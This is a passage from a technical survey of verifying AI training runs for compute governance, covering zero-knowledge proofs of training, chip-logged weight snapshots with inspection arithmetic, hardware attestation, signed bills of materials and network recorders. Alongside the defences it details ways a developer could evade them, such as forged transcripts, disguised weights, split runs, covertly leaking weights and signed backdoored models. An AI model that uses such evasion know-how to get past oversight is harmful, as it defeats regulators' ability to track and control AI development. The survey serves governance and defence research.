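where R is the root of a hash tree, W₀ is the starting weights and ∘ again means joining end to end. The specification describes one complete training step and stays private. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain. Recorders on the cables between servers separately hash the traffic. Without them, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

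When the auditor challenges a step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation on its own chips and passes the results to a proof program. The program proves that the results match the published hashes and follow from one another. It splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, which are whole numbers, and proves that the chip multiplied, added and rounded them correctly. Proving each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. The method works only if the chips give exactly the same result every time, so the developer has to use deterministic software.

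Proving every entry of every matrix product would take far too long. With exact numbers, the usual shortcut for checking C = A × B is to pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. In floating-point arithmetic the two sides round differently, so this test would reject correct results. The auditor instead checks 4,605 random entries of each product. The chance of missing every wrong entry is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20, if 1% of the entries are wrong, but over 95% if one in 100,000 is wrong.

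Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion weights. Even with this sampling, a proof of one full step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of their example run would take those chips 80 years and cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. They therefore suggest full proofs for only ten steps, plus 10,600 smaller challenges that each cover between one operation and six layers. This would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget.

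Their plan is a spot check, like proof-of-learning, but it checks each selected part more exactly and keeps the contents private. If a developer falsified 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, full proofs of ten randomly chosen steps would miss all the false ones about 90% of the time. The smaller challenges improve the odds of detection only if they land on a false operation. Some rules need less checking. If a developer trained on twice the declared data, half the steps would use undeclared examples, and seven random inspections of the inputs would find one 99% of the time. The developer can also commit in advance to a limit on total computation, and every step's proof then checks a running count against that limit.

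Most of the scheme is still a plan:

| Part | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deterministic training | Measured: 1.6% to 8.2% slower, for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips |
| Hashing during training | Early version slowed training by 1.6% to 3.3%; the target is 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Time and cost of proofs | Calculated from assumed speeds |
| Floating-point proof of a language model's full backward pass | Not demonstrated |
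| Matching recorded traffic to the training data and weights | Unsolved |
| Working proof of concept | Projected within about 36 months |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass the greatest risk. Their first target is a model with a million weights, and they say they would have to redesign the protocol if they failed to reach it. The cost estimate is also optimistic, because it counts only 2,048 tokens per step. They put the training of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about 16 trillion tokens, or about 160 million for each of the 100,000 steps. Proving a whole step would cost much more than estimated, unless the auditor also sampled within the batch.

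Hardware faults are another problem, since chips occasionally flip a bit without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such faults in a run of this size, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of the largest models.

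### Proving how a finished model performs

A prover can avoid the cost of proving each step by making a different claim. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their system a proof of training, but it proves how well a finished checkpoint performs on a test. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
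3. The auditor chooses the test text, which the trainer has not seen before.
4. The trainer runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights give the claimed result.

Because the trainer commits first, it can't adjust the weights to suit the test. The proof covers one forward pass, so the time needed to produce it does not depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with checking in under half a second. They obtained these times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, and did not time a complete proof. They call their system, zkLLMPoT, more efficient than Kaizen, which takes 15 minutes per step, but Kaizen proves how the weights were produced and zkLLMPoT does not.

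The prover's secret input consists only of the weights and the values the model computes from them, so the prover doesn't need the training data, the seed or an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on biomedical text, reaches a loss of 0.99 on the auditor's test and gets a certificate. A thief who copies the weights can commit to them, take the same test and get a certificate for 0.99 too. Both certificates are valid because the weights do reach that loss. The thief's commitment would not reveal the copying, since a hiding commitment contains fresh random numbers and looks different each time.

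Liang and colleagues' method also lets a trainer prove that a checkpoint improves on an earlier one. A thief who has both checkpoints can prove the same thing, and if the earlier one is a public model, the thief only needs to steal the later one. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

### A valid proof without a name

A proof of the full training path is better evidence of who did the computing. A thief who has only the finished weights would need to find data and settings that lead exactly to them. But in the invented case, Birch, its contract engineers and Alder all had access to the data and settings, so any of them could produce the proof. They could also copy it, because a finished proof of this kind is a file that anyone can check and that stays valid whoever presents it.

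Cedar, the sponsor, doesn't appear in the proof, which covers only the data, the procedure and the weights. As with an ordinary transcript, these could be the same whoever paid for the run. Zero knowledge also hides clues that a verifier might find in an ordinary transcript, such as Cedar's customer records in the data or its internal project names in the code.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the developer publish a hash before training, but the hash has no field for a person or company. They already extend it with an optional term for promised limits, and a developer could add a public key in the same way. The proof could then require knowledge of the matching private key, so that Alder could not generate a proof in Birch's name. But whoever prepares the statement chooses the key, and if Birch enters its own key instead of Cedar's, the proof is still valid.

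## Weight snapshots logged by the chips

All the checks so far begin with a record that the prover hands over, so a rich sponsor can present the log of a second, honest run instead of the one it wants to hide. Shavit's 2023 design prevents this by having each chip log a hash of the weights in its memory at moments the prover can't predict. The prover must later supply a transcript that explains every hash. The log of a second run can't explain the hashes, because that run leads to different weights.

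Shavit wants governments to be able to detect large training runs that break a law or an international agreement. The design combines logging by the chips, transcripts kept at the data centre, and a directory of who owns each chip.

### How a chip takes a snapshot

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards and place one on each chip. The chips update their shards after every training step. Logging is the job of the firmware, the built-in software that controls a device at the lowest level:

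1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes it.
2. It sends a copy of the shard to the ordinary processor that manages the chip, which saves it in the prover's own storage.
3. It computes a hash of the shard.
4. It stores the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and the chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.

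The chip has to log snapshots at random times because a prover who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. The verifier gets only the hash, which doesn't reveal the weights, and can later ask the prover for the shard that produces it. The verifier checks the hash only against the prover's saved copy, then measures the distance between that copy and its own re-run.

Computing the hash need not take long. Hashing millions of values one after another would slow training considerably, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes an audit system for fine-tuning. The system instead splits the data into chunks, hashes them all at once on the AI chip, and then hashes the list of results.

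The pauses may matter more, because the chips in a run work in step and all of them may have to wait for the frozen one. Shavit's calculations use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. With 10,000 chips that makes 1,000 pauses a day, and if each lasted a second, the run would lose slightly over 1% of its time. With 100,000 chips it would lose almost 12%. Nobody has measured how long a pause would last, but at this snapshot rate the share of time lost grows with the number of chips.

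The verifier also needs to know that the chip is running the logging firmware. Chipmakers would have to sign only firmware that logs, and build chips that cannot run firmware that is unsigned or out of date. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. These measures offer no protection if the chipmaker helps the prover by hiding a way to switch off the logging.

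### What inspectors look for

An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections (the next section explains how hardware keys work and fail). Shavit therefore relies on inspections. Most physical attacks damage the chip, and the damage would be very hard to hide, especially if the chip's packaging shows when someone has opened it.

Inspectors can visit the data centre, or the owner can send the selected chips to a neutral site after removing any sensitive storage. They check three things:

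- The serial number matches the one they asked for, so the owner still has that chip and has not secretly resold it.
- The hashes in the chip's log match those the owner has reported.
- Nobody has tampered with the logging mechanism.

To choose chips at random, the verifier needs a complete list of them. Shavit thinks such a list is practical because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips. Monitors would count the chips at the factory and track them to their owners. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible.

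### How many chips to inspect

The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip, only enough to find at least one that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit gives the number to inspect in each monitoring period as

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))) × T_m/T

The symbols are:

- s, the number of chips inspected per monitoring period;
- p, the required probability of catching the run;
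- H, the size of the run in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single calculations with decimal numbers);
- a, the number of operations one chip can do per day;
- T, the length of the run in days;
- C, the number of chips the prover owns;
- f, the average number of snapshots per chip per day;
- T_m, the length of a monitoring period in days.

As an example, suppose an owner with 100,000 H100s does a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which Shavit projects for a language model with 280 billion weights. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day. The run lasts a year, monitoring periods are 30 days, each chip logs one snapshot every ten days, and p = 0.9.

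1. The run needs H/(aT) = 314 chips, or 0.314% of the owner's stock.
2. A chip takes three snapshots in 30 days on average, so the chance that it has taken at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.298% chance of having worked on the run and logged a snapshot of it.
4. Inspecting n chips misses them all with probability (1 − 0.00298)^n. This falls to 10% at n = 771.
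5. Spread over a year, that is about 63 chips every 30 days.

Shavit's table also lists 771 inspections a year, though the caption's T of 30 days would give 758. For runs that occupy a small share of the chip stock, the result is roughly 2.4 times the chip-days available in a year divided by the chip-days the run needs.

A run becomes illegal when it reaches H operations, so snapshots from before that point can't prove a violation, since the prover could have stopped before the limit. The 90% figure therefore applies only to runs of at least 2H. To catch runs that just reach the limit, the verifier would have to replace H with H/2 in the formula, which doubles the inspections to over 1,500 a year. The calculation also assumes that the chips run at full speed, which minimizes the number the run needs. At 40% of full speed, the run would need 785 chips, and about 310 inspections a year would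 be enough.

A prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more rounds in which to find them. In the example, a run on 3,819 chips for 30 days calls for 62 inspections per period. If the prover instead used 314 chips for a year and the inspectors kept to 62 per period, the chance of detection would fall only from 90% to 89.6%. Shavit finds that it falls by less than 5% even for runs a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

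*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for a more recent run, the training of GPT-5. The table applies the formula to that figure and to two legal thresholds, assuming that training takes a year and p = 0.9. The assumed chip stocks are the equivalent of 1 million H100s for one very large owner in 2026 and 20 million for the world.

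| Size of run | Chips every 30 days, one owner | Chips every 30 days, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 628 | 12,562 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-5) | 95 | 1,903 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | 63 | 1,256 |

If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit suggests, it would take about 23 inspectors to catch a training run of GPT-5's size anywhere in the world, and 153 to catch one at the EU's threshold. Shavit estimated 232 for a run of about that size, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors is therefore not the main obstacle, provided that every chip keeps a log and every country admits inspectors.

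The work after an inspection is a bigger burden. A hash doesn't show whether the shard came from a large run or a small experiment, so the prover has to supply a transcript for every snapshot on an inspected chip. In the worldwide GPT-5 case, provers would have to explain about 5,700 snapshots from 1,903 chips every 30 days. Since nobody knows in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, owners would have to keep the transcripts of all their runs, however small.

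### Proof-of-training-transcript

A prover who doesn't want to explain a snapshot honestly can omit it from the report and hope that nobody inspects the chip, or report it with a false transcript. Detecting a false transcript requires checking whether the reported transcript is the one that originally produced the snapshot, a task Shavit calls proof-of-training-transcript.

He defines a protocol as two procedures. R is what the prover has to do during training and reporting, and V is the verifier's test. If τ is the true transcript and W the resulting weights, an honest prover should almost always pass:

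Pr[V(τ, W) = accept] > 1 − δ₁

A forger uses some algorithm A to turn the true transcript into a false one, A(τ), with substantially different data or settings. The protocol is F-hard if no algorithm that takes less than F time achieves

Pr[V(A(τ), W) = accept] > 1 − δ₂

It is J-efficient if the test takes at most J time. The verifier wants 1 − δ₁ close to 1, 1 − δ₂ close to 0, a small J, and a large F.

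This is harder than proof-of-learning because the forger has the full record of the run and may be willing to spend more than the training cost, so F has to be far larger than the training time. Shavit found no protocol that provably meets this standard. He helped Choi and colleagues develop memorisation tests as a first attempt, but these can miss small additions of data.

If the protocol didn't check starting weights, a prover could pass off a snapshot of trained weights as the random starting weights. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that none exceeds the limit. Shavit prevents both by requiring every run to start from weights that a public generator produces from a short seed, so the verifier can check them. A developer who starts from an existing model would presumably have to supply that model's transcript too, as in Jia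 and colleagues' chain of trust.

The verifier has an advantage because the prover has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests will follow. The verifier can keep some of them secret, much as the IAEA does with some of its methods. The forgers who defeated proof-of-learning, by contrast, knew the tolerance and the rule for selecting updates. Even an unproven set of tests may deter a prover who doesn't know what they are.

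### Commitments logged before training

Before training starts, the prover can also hash the settings and the batches of data, and the firmware adds this hash to the chip's log, which then shows that the commitment came before the snapshots. When it commits, the prover doesn't know which weights the run will reach or when the firmware will record them, so it can't work backwards from a snapshot to a false dataset. Committing to several datasets and choosing among them later wouldn't help either, because only the one it trained on leads to the logged weights.

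An advance commitment doesn't rule out substitute data that work regardless of the weights. Choi and colleagues' data-dependent seed blocks such data for deep networks, so the two methods complement each other. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend advance commitments to reinforcement learning.

### A snapshot of only one shard

A snapshot covers a small part of a large model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most a tenth of it. A forger could try to keep the logged weights and make up the rest.

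Shavit argues informally that this is about as hard as forging a transcript for the whole model. He considers three methods:

- The forger treats the shard as a small network of its own and looks for a training run that produces it. It has no true transcript for such a network, so it faces the same problem as a thief in proof-of-learning.
- The forger keeps the original transcript and changes the data. The false data must give the shard exactly the same inputs and gradients at every step, with a plausible loss that falls over time.
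- The forger invents the surrounding layers. Those layers need a believable training history too, and must also pass the right inputs and gradients to the shard.

The argument holds only if the shard contains weights from more than one layer. The developer decides how to divide the model, and a dishonest one could give each chip only part of a single layer.

The verifier will often have more than one shard. At p = 0.9, inspectors find an average of 2.3 chips from the run, and the chance of finding at least two is about 67%. The prover also has to report the hashes from all its chips, including those that nobody inspects. A false transcript must therefore fit every snapshot the prover has reported from the run, and each snapshot the prover leaves out raises the risk that an inspector will find an unreported one.

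### Trusted clusters

To test a transcript, someone has to re-run parts of it, but the prover won't want to give the verifier its weights and data. Shavit proposes doing this on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides accept and that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The procedure is:

1. The prover reports the snapshot hashes, together with hashes of the settings, data and checkpoints in each transcript.
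2. The verifier chooses which segments to test and gives the cluster their hashes.
3. The prover loads the actual files, and the cluster confirms that they match.
4. The cluster starts from a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the snapshot, and checks that the matching part of its result is within the tolerance of the logged shard.
5. It reports only whether the transcript passed.

The verifier can then use the same cluster to test whether the run followed the rules, for example by examining a sample of the data or measuring the finished model's abilities.

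*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests an arrangement in which neither side has to trust the other completely. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, while the prover would control the room around them. The prover could search people for storage devices as they leave and block radio signals with a metal enclosure. It would also limit how much information leaves the room, so the verifier might learn only that a test had passed.

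Such clusters may be difficult to maintain. Rounding differs between types of chip, so Shavit thinks each type may need its own cluster. To reduce the work, he also suggests that the verifier could ask for extra checkpoints between two logged ones, which the prover could recompute in its own data centre. A forger who had never done that part of the training might be unable to produce convincing checkpoints.

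### Work and chips that escape the log

The firmware first has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging the region that the prover says contains the weights, along with the compiled program, so that the verifier can later check the claim against the source code. A stricter option is to let chips run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed.

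Neither option fully deals with a prover who disguises the weights. For example, a program could scramble them with a secret key and restore each piece only when needed. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed finding deliberately disguised weights and data as an unsolved research problem, even where the verifier can trust the chip's system software.

The same chips also run climate models and other scientific software, which creates a similar problem because this software has no weights to log. Shavit saw no easy way to tell this work from training and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt. Inspections could then show only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the prover allowed the verifier to monitor. Chips that run finished models are easier to handle, because the prover can explain their snapshots with the transcript of the model they are running.

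*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested them on owners who disguise their work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that slowing training by about 20% might be enough to make it look like ordinary use of a model.

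There are two proposed ways to make training harder to disguise. Inspectors could briefly read the code while recording the chips' power use, then check later measurements against that pattern. Owners could also divide their chips into groups of about 128, linked by connections fast enough to exchange text but too slow for training. The second method needs little new technology, but advances in training over slow connections could make it useless.

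Older chips are another gap. In 2023, Shavit wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. He expected these older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. But manufacturers have sold many more, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped almost 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A forbidden run would need only a small fraction of that number, since about 5,200 H100s at 40% of full speed could do GPT-5's training computation in a year.

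### Runs split among several owners

The formula assumes that one owner holds all the chips in a run. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 H100s each and divide the run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP equally, so that each contributes about 31 chips. A verifier who inspects the usual 771 chips a year at only one company has a 21% chance of finding the run, instead of 90%. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one large prover and sampling from their combined stock. In this example, 7,700 inspections a year, or 770 per company, would restore the 90% chance of detection.

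This works only if no significant group of chip owners is exempt. Rahman estimates that developers can now do frontier-scale training across many clusters, each too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. Shavit would exempt individuals and small research projects to spare them the effort, but a developer who wanted to hide a run would then have a reason to spread it among them.

A customer can also split a training run by renting chips from several cloud companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that regulators might notice this from the amount of data the sites exchange, but would struggle to unless the cloud companies shared information. The sites may also communicate rarely. In *INTELLECT-1*, a model trained over the internet, the sites synchronised only every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern.

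Snapshots don't depend on recognising this traffic, because each site's chips still hold weights from the shared model. A cloud company could try to report its part as a small, separate run. But each synchronisation would change the weights in a way that training on the company's own data wouldn't, so a re-run across one of those points should fail to reproduce the logged weights. An honest account would have to include the updates from the other sites, which would reveal that those sites exist.

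A snapshot by itself can be traced only to the chip's owner. If inspectors find one on Alder's chips, the directory lists Alder as their owner, but Birch has the transcript. Alder could answer the inspectors only if its contracts required customers to keep transcripts and hand them over. To help decide whether a cloud company or its customer is to blame for a violation, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations. A report would then point to the customer, and a failure to report could suggest that the company was involved. This rule would give Alder a reason to name Birch, but Alder may never have heard of Cedar.

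### How close the design is to use

Scher and Thiergart rated the parts of such a system in November 2024, with rough estimates of the time needed to develop them:

| Part | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Directory of chip owners | High | under 1 year |
| Training transcripts kept by data centres | High | under 1 year |
| Provably random starting weights | High | under 1 year |
| Weight logging on the chip | Medium | 1–5 years |
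| Proof-of-training-transcript | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Trusted data centre | Medium | 1–6 years |

The estimate for proof-of-training-transcript looks optimistic. Scher and Thiergart themselves say it is unclear how well the method would withstand a determined cheat, and that it may never be possible to show that a given transcript is the only feasible one. They think weight logging is probably worth trying even on existing chips.

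Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the hardware and expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be too weak. They point out that manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production. They think separate devices attached to the chips may be easier to secure, since the manufacturer wouldn't have to trade security against the AI chip's speed.

In April 2026, Ansari placed proof-of-learning and Shavit's extension of it in the category "requires R&D", which covers methods that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Physical inspections, by contrast, are possible today. In September 2026, Liu and Sharma still described methods for certifying training with dedicated hardware as formal sketches, citing the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

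Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms of this kind would take chip companies 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the companies started in late 2026, enough chips would be keeping logs sometime between 2032 and 2034.

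## Signatures from hardware, training platforms and network recorders

Current data-centre chips can sign a statement of what they are and which software they started with, but chips that log their own weights are years away. Some training platforms sign a list of what went into each model, and researchers have designed a recorder that hashes all traffic on a data centre's outside links. Such evidence can help show where and when a run took place. Its reliability depends on who controls the signing key and the machine, and that may be the party under suspicion.

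### How a chip signs a statement about itself

An attestation is a statement signed with a key held in hardware. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Someone who can't see the machine checks it as follows:

1. During production, the chipmaker gives each chip its own secret key and signs a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
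2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the chipmaker, and compares each measurement with the published value for approved software.

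Nvidia brought this protection from ordinary processors to AI chips with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the exchange of a nonce, a signed reply and reference values for those chips.

The nonce prevents replay, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. An operator could save Monday's reply and then load different software, but Tuesday's challenge contains a new nonce, so the old reply would fail. The measurements cover only what the machine loaded at launch, so they don't change if someone later exploits a flaw in the approved software.

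### What the attestation leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that a check on one of the company's AI chips (GPUs) can return. The current version has 31 entries per chip. About two thirds record whether the check itself went properly, for example whether the certificates were valid and the nonce matched. Most of the others give the chip's model and unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging were on. An optional entry identifies the chip's connections to the switches that link it to other chips.

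The list has no entry for the training data, the weights, the customer or whoever paid. In the invented case, Alder's chips would return the same responses whether Birch was training Cedar's model or running a weather simulation.

A verifier can learn about the training only if the measured software reports it. The server's ordinary processor can attest to the whole software environment of a rented machine. Suppose this environment contains a single training program, which hashes the dataset at the start and the weights at the end and has the hardware sign both hashes. A verifier who has read the program's code then has good evidence that the machine produced those weights from those data. The demonstration that Aguirre and Millet describe binds inputs to weights in much the same way. But if users can load their own scripts after launch, the measurement is the same whichever script they run.

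Hardware attestation is also limited in how many GPUs it can cover. In April 2026, Ansari named the lack of support for work spread over several GPUs as the central obstacle. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a system of newer chips that encrypts the links between GPUs and releases the keys only after the attestation checks succeed. This removes the obstacle within one multi-GPU system, but the largest training runs use thousands of chips. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* calls hardware attestation promising but not yet available at that scale.

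*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) works with unprotected GPUs. It keeps the weights, the optimiser and the random numbers in a protected area of the CPU, sends the gradient calculations to the GPU, and recomputes a random sample of them. Liu and Sharma divide the work similarly, but protect their signing program by scrambling its code rather than isolating it in hardware.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a future chip could count its clock cycles and sign the total, which a verifier could compare with the amount of computation in a transcript. An owner might tamper with the counter. The owner might also leave some chips out of the report, so the verifier would need to know which chips were connected. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows that the company's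 newer network cards and switches can attest to their own hardware and firmware, which could help to identify the equipment in a cluster.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied the chip's signing key to another machine.

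### One company behind the check

Many verifiers leave the comparison of measurements to the chipmaker. Nvidia runs an online service that examines the evidence and returns a signed result. Intel's own service checks Intel processors itself but forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's, so a certificate from Intel is not an independent check of the GPU. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns an error.

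This is acceptable for a cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia, but harder to accept for a government that doubts whether a company under a rival's jurisdiction would refuse to certify a false key.

According to its privacy notice, Nvidia collects IP addresses and the GPUs' unique identities through the online service, and deletes them once it no longer needs them. An IP address might lead an investigator to Alder or Birch, but only if the investigator requests it before Nvidia deletes it.

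### Signed bills of materials

A bill of materials for a trained model lists its training data, any earlier model it was built on, the settings and the software. In *AIBoMGen*, a prototype that researchers at Ghent University and the research centre imec presented in January 2026, the training platform writes and signs this list, so nobody has to rely on the developer's description.

An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the settings to the platform, which trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment and computing resources used. The platform hashes the data, models, logs and performance figures, then signs both the bill of materials and a file linking inputs to outputs. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash.

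Creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That added about 3% to a run of 13 seconds and less than 0.2% to one of 231 seconds. The tests used small models on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing takes longer for larger files, but it should still add little to the total time. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take under 14 minutes, compared with weeks of training.

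The more serious drawback is that engineers can't run their own code on the platform, because code that escaped its controls could falsify the record. *AIBoMGen* supports only approved workflows for classification and regression on images and tables. Its designers considered trusted execution environments, which might allow users to run their own scripts, but rejected them for the first version because they need special hardware. The designers also point to earlier security flaws in Intel's versions.

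Anyone who relies on the record has to trust the platform's operator, the isolation of its containers and the safety of its private key. The same key signs every record, so a signature shows that a record came from the platform but not whose run it describes. The designers suggest that each approved organisation could later have its own key. In the invented case, that key would point to Birch, not to Cedar. The designers also imagine that a government consumer-protection agency could back the platform, which would help if the companies renting out chips were untrustworthy.

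Developers can also sign their own models. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, is best known for signed labels that record where photographs came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these labels to datasets and models. The label on a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the additional data as ingredients. A developer can label every checkpoint, listing the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. The developer can also attach an attestation of the device it used.

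The result looks like the chain of trust in proof-of-learning, but nobody checks any link by re-running it. A signed label can name its author, and Balan and colleagues note that C2PA supports verified identity claims. They also warn that someone who compromises photo-editing software that holds a signing key could forge signatures on any image. Training software that signs its own output has the same weakness.

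### A valid signature on a false history

Attackers have already obtained valid signatures for malicious software. Early in 2026, they compromised a component in the automated build system of LiteLLM, a software library for language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* uses the case to show that a hijacked build system can insert malicious code and still sign the result, because the signature comes from the legitimate system.

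The same paper considers an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a backdoored model with a complete set of valid signatures. An auditor can't expose the model by repeating the training, because honest re-runs don't match exactly either. Signing schemes such as in-toto, which AIBoMGen uses, therefore require a verifier to trust whoever signed for the model instead of the model file itself.

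This objection is weaker where training can be replayed exactly, which so far works only on single chips. There, the signed record would fix the inputs, and any difference in the output would be evidence of a false history. For other runs, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* proposes separating the steps that always give the same result, such as preparing the data or compressing the finished model. An auditor can check those steps by hash, so only the training itself depends on the signature.

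If Alder ran the platform and wanted to help Cedar, it could sign a bill of materials for a run that never took place, and every hash and signature check would succeed. An outside attacker would have to break into the platform first.

### Recorders outside the chip

A verifier who trusts neither the operator nor the chipmaker needs evidence from equipment that it can watch. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every link between a cluster and the outside world. It works in four stages:

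1. It intercepts each packet of data, usually at a point where a gateway has already removed the internet encryption.
2. It replaces details that could hide a message, such as port numbers, with random values, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.
4. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the prover an identical copy of what the verifier receives. Both sides can note the time.

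The random values come from a digital coin flip. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result. Each side relies on its own components and monitors the other's through splitters, so the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya and colleagues consider this important because, according to a survey they cite, no single technique can rule out tampering by a capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture.

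Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover sends the data they were computed from to an isolated facility that repeats the computation. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks find at least one false record 96% of the time. The prover has to store all its traffic so that it can supply this data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would be at most 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips answering customers' prompts at full speed, and that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

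Nobody has built the device yet. A Python simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so speed is probably not the main difficulty. Cankaya and colleagues say specialists should try to defeat the design, but this has not happened yet.

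They designed the device for answers sent to customers, but its hashes could also tie a training transcript to a place and time. Suppose a recorder at Alder's data centre hashes a dataset going in on 1 March and weights coming out on 30 March. If Birch later presents a transcript and the stored traffic, and the data and weights match those hashes, the verifier knows that both files passed through that building by those dates. Birch can't backdate the files, because the verifier has had the hashes and its own timestamps since March.

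These hashes would not prove that the training happened between the two dates, because Birch could have trained the model elsewhere and brought the weights in disguised as data. Recorders on the cables inside the cluster would give better evidence, because the chips exchange results throughout the training. Cankaya and colleagues leave those recorders to later work, which would face the same unsolved matching problem as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan.

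Weights could also leave without an identifiable record. Re-running a language model doesn't always give the same words, and a prover can hide information in the variation that the verifier has to allow. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

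Even an openly recorded delivery doesn't show who received the model. The device hashes packet contents but not connection details, so the hash would be the same whether the weights went to Cedar or anyone else. A verifier would need the operator's ordinary network logs to find the destination.

### When the operator is a suspect

Trusted execution environments are designed to resist software attacks, including those from a hostile operating system, but not attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) so concludes that a verifier has to judge the machine's surroundings separately. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken their hardware attestation.

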